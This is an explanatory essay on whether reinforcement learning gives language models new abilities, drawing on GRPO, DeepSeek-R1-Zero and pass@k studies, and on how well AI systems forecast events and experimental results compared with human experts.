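The result shows that a system can produce far more proofs than it was first given and still need people's help to begin. It doesn't show that AlphaProof surpassed people's ability, because the best contestants scored higher and the organisers already had solutions to every problem. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers also found AlphaProof to be limited on other kinds of difficult problem.

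### What carries over to language

AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because it knew exactly what position each move would produce. Lean gives a theorem prover the same advantage, and a programming environment usually gives it to a model that writes code. A model that advises a person can't try 1,600 replies and see how the person would respond to each. It could simulate the person, but the simulation would depend on what the model had learned from people. The Diplomacy results show that an agent that practices with the wrong partners can be badly prepared for real ones.

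These systems could also make many attempts quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. Short mathematics problems and small programs can be attempted at a similarly high rate, but running a company or treating a chronic illness can't, even where the eventual result is easy to measure.

Go also has an exact score, though the researchers had to choose the scoring rules carefully. Human scoring assumes that the players have finished settling their borders, which a beginner program doesn't do, so AlphaGo Zero trained with rules that can score any final position. No such rules exist for an essay or legal advice, so language models have to learn from human judgement or a partial check, each of which has weaknesses.

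The opponent is the hardest part of self-play to replace. It keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a result carries the most information. Search also provides a target for every move, not just a final result. RL for language models often gives one score to a whole answer, on problems that don't get harder as the model improves. Absolute Zero's problem-setter adjusts the difficulty, but R-Zero declined after a few rounds, so this doesn't guarantee lasting progress. A stronger model can supply a target for every token, as in DeepSeek's distillation, but the student will run out of things to learn unless the teacher improves too.

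These game systems also mastered one game at a time, and skill at one may transfer poorly even to a similar game. When Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network played a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, its rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539. Language models are more general but weaker at chess. In the same study, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that learned mainly from text, reached 1,755 on Lichess without any training designed for chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that, to its authors' knowledge, no language model had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. Chess suits learning from results because it has exact rules, a clear score, a ready supply of opponents and attempts that take little compute, but that doesn't make a general model good at chess unless developers also train it to play.

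## Whether rewarding correct results adds ability or brings out what the base model had

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, so its skill at Go had to come from its own games. A language model has already learned from text when RL starts, so a higher score afterwards is harder to interpret. RL may have taught the model something new, or only made it more likely to write answers that the base model could already produce occasionally. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by giving base models many attempts at each problem.

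### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 answers, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

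| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When few answers are correct, training strongly reinforces each correct one. But if all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

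Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a question with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If a model solves a question 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 0.16 per cent if the model solves the question only once in 10,000 attempts. A question that gives no training signal can still become solvable, because the model may learn something useful from other questions.

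### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RL on a base model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model (671 billion parameters, 37 billion used for each token). DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would try. The prompt asked the model to reason first and then answer, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the right format. DeepSeek did not score individual reasoning steps or use a learned reward model.

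The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek measured its progress on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. The model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent, far above the average human contestant's score. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce these results, lists an earlier figure of 71.0 per cent for single answers.

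The answers also became much longer. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the typical length and the score jumped. So part of the improvement came from spending more computation on each problem. Using that computation well is a skill, but the result doesn't show whether the training added it or the base model already had it.

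DeepSeek gives a reason to think that much of R1-Zero's ability came from its pretraining text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. This let the base model write plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose. R1-Zero had therefore already learned from demonstrations during pretraining, and only its later RL training did without them.

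DeepSeek's later R1 model offers a rough test of whether demonstrations hold a model back. After training on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, R1 scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, and a first round of RL raised this to 74.0. After further demonstrations and RL, the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, slightly better than R1-Zero. It did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 per cent against 88.1) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8).

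These differences are consistent with DeepSeek's suspicion, but the two models' training differed in other ways. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and trained it on general tasks such as writing. R1 improved on R1-Zero mostly in usefulness to people. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well answers suit users' requests, R1 scored 87.6 per cent and R1-Zero scored 24.7 per cent.

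### One attempt or many

A measure called pass@k helps to separate problems that have become solvable from problems that a model merely solves more reliably. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, and after RL it solves 80 per cent of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

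| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 50 | 64% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model solves more problems when given more than 80 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer. In this example, RL made the model forty times as likely to solve an average problem, but it made no new problems solvable, and the model could no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

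Researchers can't observe p directly, so they generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random draw of k answers from the n includes a correct one. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for two attempts is 50 per cent.

### When base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in this way. For mathematics, they used 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models, an 8 billion parameter Llama model, and versions of these that other researchers had trained with RL. They also tested 7 and 14 billion parameter models on programming and a 7 billion parameter model on mathematics with diagrams. Base models got the same prompts as their trained versions,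 with no worked examples.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually surpassed them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model at 128 attempts. Two RL-trained models known for strong AIME results scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models with one attempt, but the base models scored higher when given enough attempts.

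Yue and colleagues also ran their own training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems to see how the effect develops. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
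| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 updates, when the score for 256 attempts had hardly fallen. After that, the model improved mainly on its training problems, and it could solve fewer of the new ones within 256 attempts. Other RL algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues tried six, and after 150 updates, models trained with three of them scored above the base model at 256 attempts on new problems, by less than one percentage point. The evidence that RL failed to make more problems solvable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always makes fewer solvable.

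Lists of the individual problems show the same pattern. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Lower variety in the trained model's answers explains part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it tends to write. That supports the view that RL selected lines of reasoning the base model already had, but this check covered only two AIME problems.

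Yue and colleagues suggest why RL has taken Go programs further than language models. There are so many possible texts that RL needs a base model to get its first successes, but the base model also determines which answers RL tries. An answer very unlike the base model's usual ones is probably nonsense, so it earns no reward and becomes even less likely. They present this as a limit of current methods. They think better exploration might overcome it, and so might tasks in which a model acts many times and sees the consequences. For the second idea, they cite Silver and Sutton's essay.

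### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A single success in hundreds of attempts may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and 64 per cent within 1,024, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used for AIME.

They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could occasionally guess the answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six.

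Even a solution that passed this inspection can contain errors. The researchers present one such solution, to a problem about residents who own various items, as an example of the base model's correct reasoning. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 where it should have 905. The two mistakes cancel out and give the correct answer, 73.

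The programming results are a better defence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the base models caught up there too. So luck can't explain the whole finding, but it could explain a good part of the AIME scores at the largest numbers of attempts. Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and others (2025) replied with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Cai and colleagues cite those results as evidence that RL encourages correct reasoning. The stricter measure deals with lucky guesses, but it depends on another language model to judge the solutions, because people can't read thousands of them.

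### Copying a stronger model compared with learning from rewards

Imitation increased the number of problems a model could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests. They examined a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written solutions. It did much better than its base model at every number of attempts, including the largest, whereas an RL-trained version of the same base model did not.

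DeepSeek found a similar difference when models had one attempt at each problem. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that, from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, RL reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and imitation of R1 reached 72.6 per cent. Other developers later narrowed the gap. An RL method called VAPO raised that base model to 60.4 per cent. Xiaomi trained its own 7-billion-parameter base model by RL alone and reached 56.4 per cent, slightly more than the 55.5 per cent reached by the model of the same size trained to imitate R1. The results clearly depend heavily on the base model and the details of the training.

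These results show that a small model can fail to learn a skill through RL without being too small for it. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to solve many more AIME problems by copying good solutions than it had through DeepSeek's RL. Those solutions came from a model that had already learned from rewards, so the results don't show that imitation is the better way to discover solutions. Further RL could also improve such a student. Skywork-OR1, which continued training the 32-billion-parameter student with RL, reached 79.7 per cent.

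### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others trained a model for more than 2,000 updates on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles and science questions. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak. Cai and colleagues count this among the evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve.

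*ProRL* compared the trained model with the model it started from and gave both the same number of attempts, so extra sampling can't explain the difference. But the experiment changed the range of tasks as well as the length of training. Puzzles that the starting model had seldom seen in training may have been easier to improve on than competition mathematics. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters. It had already been trained on R1's solutions, so the study is about RL after imitation.

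*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several other RL-trained versions of the same starting model and found that most were not meaningfully better than it. One project's reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent disappeared in the retest. Two other versions improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, which suggests they were overfitted to the older problems. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests. In a test of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, whether they favour RL or the base model.

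### Making unlikely steps reliable

A model that can do every step of a problem may still almost never solve the whole problem. If it gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all five right in

0.3⁵ = 0.24%

of its attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 70 per cent, the figure becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL can produce new abilities in this way, since the model practises single steps, which it solves often enough to get rewards, and can then solve problems that used to be out of reach.

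The researchers tested this on four invented systems of calculation, so the exact problems couldn't have appeared in the models' training text. In one system, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two three-letter groups letter by letter, starting again at A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. The models trained on 12,800 single operations like this one for just 100 updates. The researchers then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row.

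Researchers took problems that a starting model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and counted a problem as newly solvable only if the trained model solved it at least 12.5 per cent of the time. By this standard, 22.6 per cent of the problems became solvable, and the trained models solved them in about 60 per cent of attempts on average. Accuracy fell with each extra operation roughly as the multiplication predicts.

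Whether these abilities are new depends partly on the definition. A model that succeeds in 0.24 per cent of its attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If it does succeed, Yue and colleagues would count the problem as already within the base model's reach. For longer problems, this distinction stops mattering in practice. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in 30 billion attempts. Raising the success rate to 95 per cent per step would let it solve the problem in more than a third of attempts. Nobody could use the first model to solve the problem, even though it could in principle write the solution.

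The experiment controls well for what the models had seen and how long the training problems were. But it compares each trained model with its starting point, not with a model that imitated correct single steps. More reliable steps might help just as much if they came from demonstrations, so the result supports training on steps more than it supports outcome rewards. The models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. The multiplication doesn't depend on model size, but in a real research problem nobody knows the steps in advance, so the model would have to find them.

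Training also made the models worse at some single operations they had previously done well. The decline was noticeable in the Llama and Gemma models and much smaller in the Qwen models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RL raising the average reward, which can go up while scores on particular problems go down. The same trade-off could explain why Yue and colleagues' models could no longer solve some problems after training.

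### Giving help on problems the model never solves

If every attempt at a problem fails, a short demonstration may be enough for RL to start working. Cai and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, and repeated this three times, to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student learned to imitate them. The student then practised with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not all hopeless. The researchers went through these stages three times, remeasuring the problems' difficulty each time.

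On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, another set of competition problems, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model never solved a problem. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

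Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Ordinary RL raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent with 256 attempts, compared with 33.3 per cent for the new method. But it lowered a Llama model's score on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent. So ordinary RL sometimes increases the number of problems a model can solve, and results from one family of models may not apply to another.

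It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from RL, because the researchers didn't test models that learned only from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model makes more problems solvable, and even a few dozen solutions can at least teach a model a more successful way to set out its work.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter student of a later R1, solved no AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, while the older and smaller student in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* scored 55.5 per cent. If the model often ran out of space or gave its answers in the wrong format, training could have raised its score without making it better at mathematics. Cai and colleagues also give two different one-attempt scores on MATH500 for the same trained model, 63.9 per cent in their main results and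 46.1 in an appendix. The scores for 256 attempts agree, but the study supports the idea of helping with unsolved problems better than it supports the size of the effect.

None of these comparisons of base and trained models went above 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion. A larger base model should solve more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more correct solutions to reinforce. It might also leave fewer problems that only the trained model can solve. The companies behind the mathematical results of 2026 haven't published such comparisons for the models that produced them, so we can't tell from the smaller models whether RL at that scale mostly selects solutions the base model could already produce.

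### Why checking can be easier to learn than answering

RL sometimes does better than imitation even when both start from the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) examines why this happens with human feedback. Developers can train a language model directly on people's comparisons, or they can use the comparisons to train a reward model and then use RL. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and it may contain less. The paper shows that under idealised assumptions both methods should produce the same language model, yet in practice the method with RL often works better.

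Their explanation is that a rule for judging answers can be much simpler than a rule for producing them. To imitate the second half of an entry such as "10403, 101, 103", a model has to learn to factor the first number, but to judge whether the entry is correct, it only has to multiply the other two. Many ways of producing factors will fit a short list and then fail on new numbers, but a few examples may be enough to identify multiplication as the right check. RL can then train the model on any number of new products and keep only the ways of answering that pass this check.

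In Foster and colleagues' formula for imitation, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, which gives a rough idea of how many fewer examples it takes to learn a check than a way of answering. As an invented example, suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways of answering but only 2²⁰ possible checks. Learning the check would then take about a fiftieth as many examples. RL then uses computation, without adding information to the data, to work out which answers the check allows, much as AlphaGo Zero worked out good moves from the rules of Go.

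Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation with small models that summarised Reddit posts. In one experiment, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complicated than judging one. In another, the score measured how closely a summary matched a hidden human-written one, so judging a summary required about as much knowledge as writing it. RL lost its advantage in both experiments, as the explanation predicts.

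RL should have a particularly large advantage over imitation when the reward is verifiable, because developers already have the check and the model doesn't need to learn it. The model still has to find answers that pass. For example, when the task is to factor a number into two primes of several hundred digits each, multiplying the primes to check an answer is easy, but that doesn't help a model that never guesses the right pair. RL should also help little where no simple check exists. To judge a claim about when someone was born, a model has to know the date, in which case it could have given the answer itself.

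## Whether models predict events or only what people would say

Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Most tests can't separate these two abilities, because people have already written the answers down. A test can separate them only if the answer didn't exist when people wrote the training text, for instance because an election hadn't happened yet or nobody had run the experiment.

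### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts of this kind with the Brier score. For each event, they take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They square the gaps and average them, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80 per cent probability and eight of them happen, the forecaster's score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16.

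| Probability given to every event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The score is best when the stated probability matches how often the events happen. Similarly, the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers choose each word, but the score's target is an event rather than a writer's choice of word.

### Models against the best human forecasters

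Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of questions about the future. Some questions come from templates filled in with real data, such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), superforecasters outperformed every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

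By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much about 41 per cent of the time by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models.

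The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones, so the result depends on how well the scores are adjusted for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, has published other criticisms. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

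Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts contests in which people and programs answer the same questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

A contest that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026 was a better test of whether bots depend on human opinion, because Metaculus hid the forecasts of its ten professional forecasters from them. Metaculus chose a team of top bots based on their results on other questions, then compared the team's combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 for bots in the second quarter of 2025. Individually,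 nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

### How much the language model contributes

These entrants are systems that combine language models with other tools and data. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Mantic, a British company, buys data that ordinary chatbots can't access. Preseen is trying to score the records of news pundits so that its system can rely on the more accurate ones.

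Metaculus provides a partial measure of what this machinery adds. It entered 65 bots that used different models but the same simple prompt, usually with a summary of the news. In spring 2026, the best of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and came 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. One of these simple bots had won the whole tournament in early 2025, so developers' additions seem to matter more than they did, although the bots that finished higher may also have used stronger models. Because the simple bots usually had news too, this comparison doesn't show how well a model would forecast from memory.

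Combining the bots' forecasts helped less. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus cautions that differences this small may be noise. Adding many more bots made the score worse because the added bots were less skilled.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that he thinks the main advantage of AI systems is how fast they do research. He says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks the models' judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe.

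A system can also borrow human forecasts by looking up the price on a prediction market. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's scoring code, the benchmark measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, so an entrant that copied the price would have an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters did better than that, scoring −0.0173. Cassi's system now ranks above them on market questions, so its forecasts must have been more accurate than the market price. However, the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions, which count for as much in the overall ranking as their 521 dataset questions.

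### Whether a good forecast is still an imitation

Taken literally, Sutton's claim doesn't fit these results. If the models could only repeat common opinion, they would forecast about as well as the public. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecaster ranked second on ForecastBench in October 2024, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

The results don't rule out a weaker version of Sutton's claim, that models predict events by predicting what a skilled person would say. Metaculus tells its simple bots that they are professional forecasters at a job interview, and reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. In effect, it asks them what a skilled person would conclude from the news, which Christiano described as one way for a model to predict how a story will turn out. If models work this way, predicting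 events and predicting what people would say are less separate than Sutton suggests, but the models could go wrong wherever skilled people do.

Progress in AI itself may be such a case. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. The shared error is consistent with models picking up forecasters' habits, such as starting from how often similar things happened in the past. It could also be a single piece of bad luck, since questions about AI progress tend to resolve the same way. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking a model to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't solve the problem.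 The model raises all its estimates without really working out what would follow from fast progress.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientific papers offer a cleaner test than the news, because nobody could look up the result before the experiment. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench for this purpose in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each question shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one real and one with different but plausible results. A person picks the version they believe. For a language model, the researchers counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice.

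Neuroscientists were right 63.4 per cent of the time, and the models averaged 81.4 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. To check whether the models had memorised the papers in training, the researchers compared how predictable each summary was for a model with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Memorised text is unusually predictable for the model but no easier to compress. The researchers found no sign of memorisation. Accuracy fell sharply when they gave the models only the sentences containing the results, so the models were also using the background and methods.

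The models here did better than the experts' own answers, using only next-token probabilities. This is direct evidence against the claim that training on next-token prediction only teaches a model what people would say. However, the task is easier than predicting a result nobody knows yet, because whoever wrote the summary knew the result and may have chosen the opening sentences to lead up to it. A model could pick up such hints better than a neuroscientist without knowing more about the brain.

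In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked models which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better in tests. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, did no better than guessing on the 1,585 test pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes and let it search for related papers, and it was right 77 per cent of the time. All the test pairs came from papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. On a set of questions about language processing, the fine-tuned model scored 64.4 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for 25 human experts.

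The system scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas, which served as a further check against leaks. That is well below 77 per cent but better than chance. Training on outcomes made the difference, although the model learned from them by imitation.

### Training on events that have already happened

Forecast accuracy can also serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model prediction-market questions, along with news headlines from before each event, and scored its forecasts by what happened. This is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense.

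It is also very noisy. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. In the three cases out of ten where it doesn't happen, a forecast of 70 per cent gets a penalty of 0.49, while a forecast of 30 per cent gets only 0.09. The better forecast reliably scores better only over many events, so the model learns little from any one of them.

Even so, the trained model was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (2026), reports that similar training lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error. Turtel's company, Lightning Rod, did the work and has a commercial interest in the method.

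A forecaster can become better calibrated without learning more about the world. In the table above, switching from 100 to 80 per cent lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the forecaster knows no more about which two of the ten events won't happen. Part of the gain from this training probably comes from the model learning how far to trust what it already knew.

Developers who train or test a model on past events have to keep the outcomes out of everything it reads, which is difficult because a web page with an old date may contain later additions. Forecasting researchers therefore generally trust tests on future events more. Some forecasting companies still rerun their systems on old questions, with the information available at the time, to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. Hindustan Times notes that no human forecaster can do this, because people can't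 forget how things turned out.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model may predict correctly without having found the process that produces the data. Brahe's records of Mars raise this question, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested it with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

They trained a network of the kind used in language models to predict the next position of planets orbiting a star, and it became very accurate, including on solar systems it hadn't seen. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

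F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned anything equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already used the force to work out orbits should need few examples to learn this. They then used a program to search for the simplest formula that fit the network's predicted forces. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and they got a different wrong formula when they repeated the search on other solar systems. The network seems to have learned several rules of thumb that each work for some orbits.

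This is a serious problem for the idea that better prediction has to lead to deeper understanding. But the training task didn't require Newton's law. Knowing the shape of a planet's elliptical orbit is enough to predict its position accurately from earlier ones, and Kepler did this without knowing about the gravitational force. The law becomes useful when something disturbs the orbit, such as a new planet passing close by. A network trained on many such disturbances might have been more likely to learn it. The network was also small, and its training data included no physics books.

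Forecasting systems may have a similar weakness with questions about the effect of an action, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. As with the drug that doctors gave only to their sickest patients, predicting the figures well isn't enough to answer such questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about the subject, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff think the systems have improved since but are still behind superforecasters. The institute is now building tests in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real city.

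### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can now run Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about a model trained on the ideas of an earlier century. In a physics version, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have to train a new model on old text alone to test this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that if they ask a modern model to pretend that it lives in 1911, its later knowledge still influences the answers.

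Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. To study how well talkie anticipates the future, they measured its surprise, defined as next-token loss divided by text length, at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

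In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in their own model, TypewriterLM, and in other historical models. But Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, had about the same level of surprise for events of every period.

Rising surprise is a poor test of foresight, even though we would expect it from a model that can't foresee events. For a model trained on text up to 1930, a description of a moon landing would be surprising partly because of the event and partly because of the vocabulary. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), surprise was higher on accounts of events after 1840 for a model trained on classical Chinese, but also for an older model whose training text included the history used in the test. A better design would follow BrainBench and pair each real event with an invented one in the same style, so that only the facts differ.

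Talkie's answers in conversation are closer to what Sutton would expect. It called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*. Many educated people of 1930 would have said the same. Yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, because its training data accidentally included later text. As with the imagined treatise on the planets, a model that repeats the opinion of the period can have learned more than its answers show.

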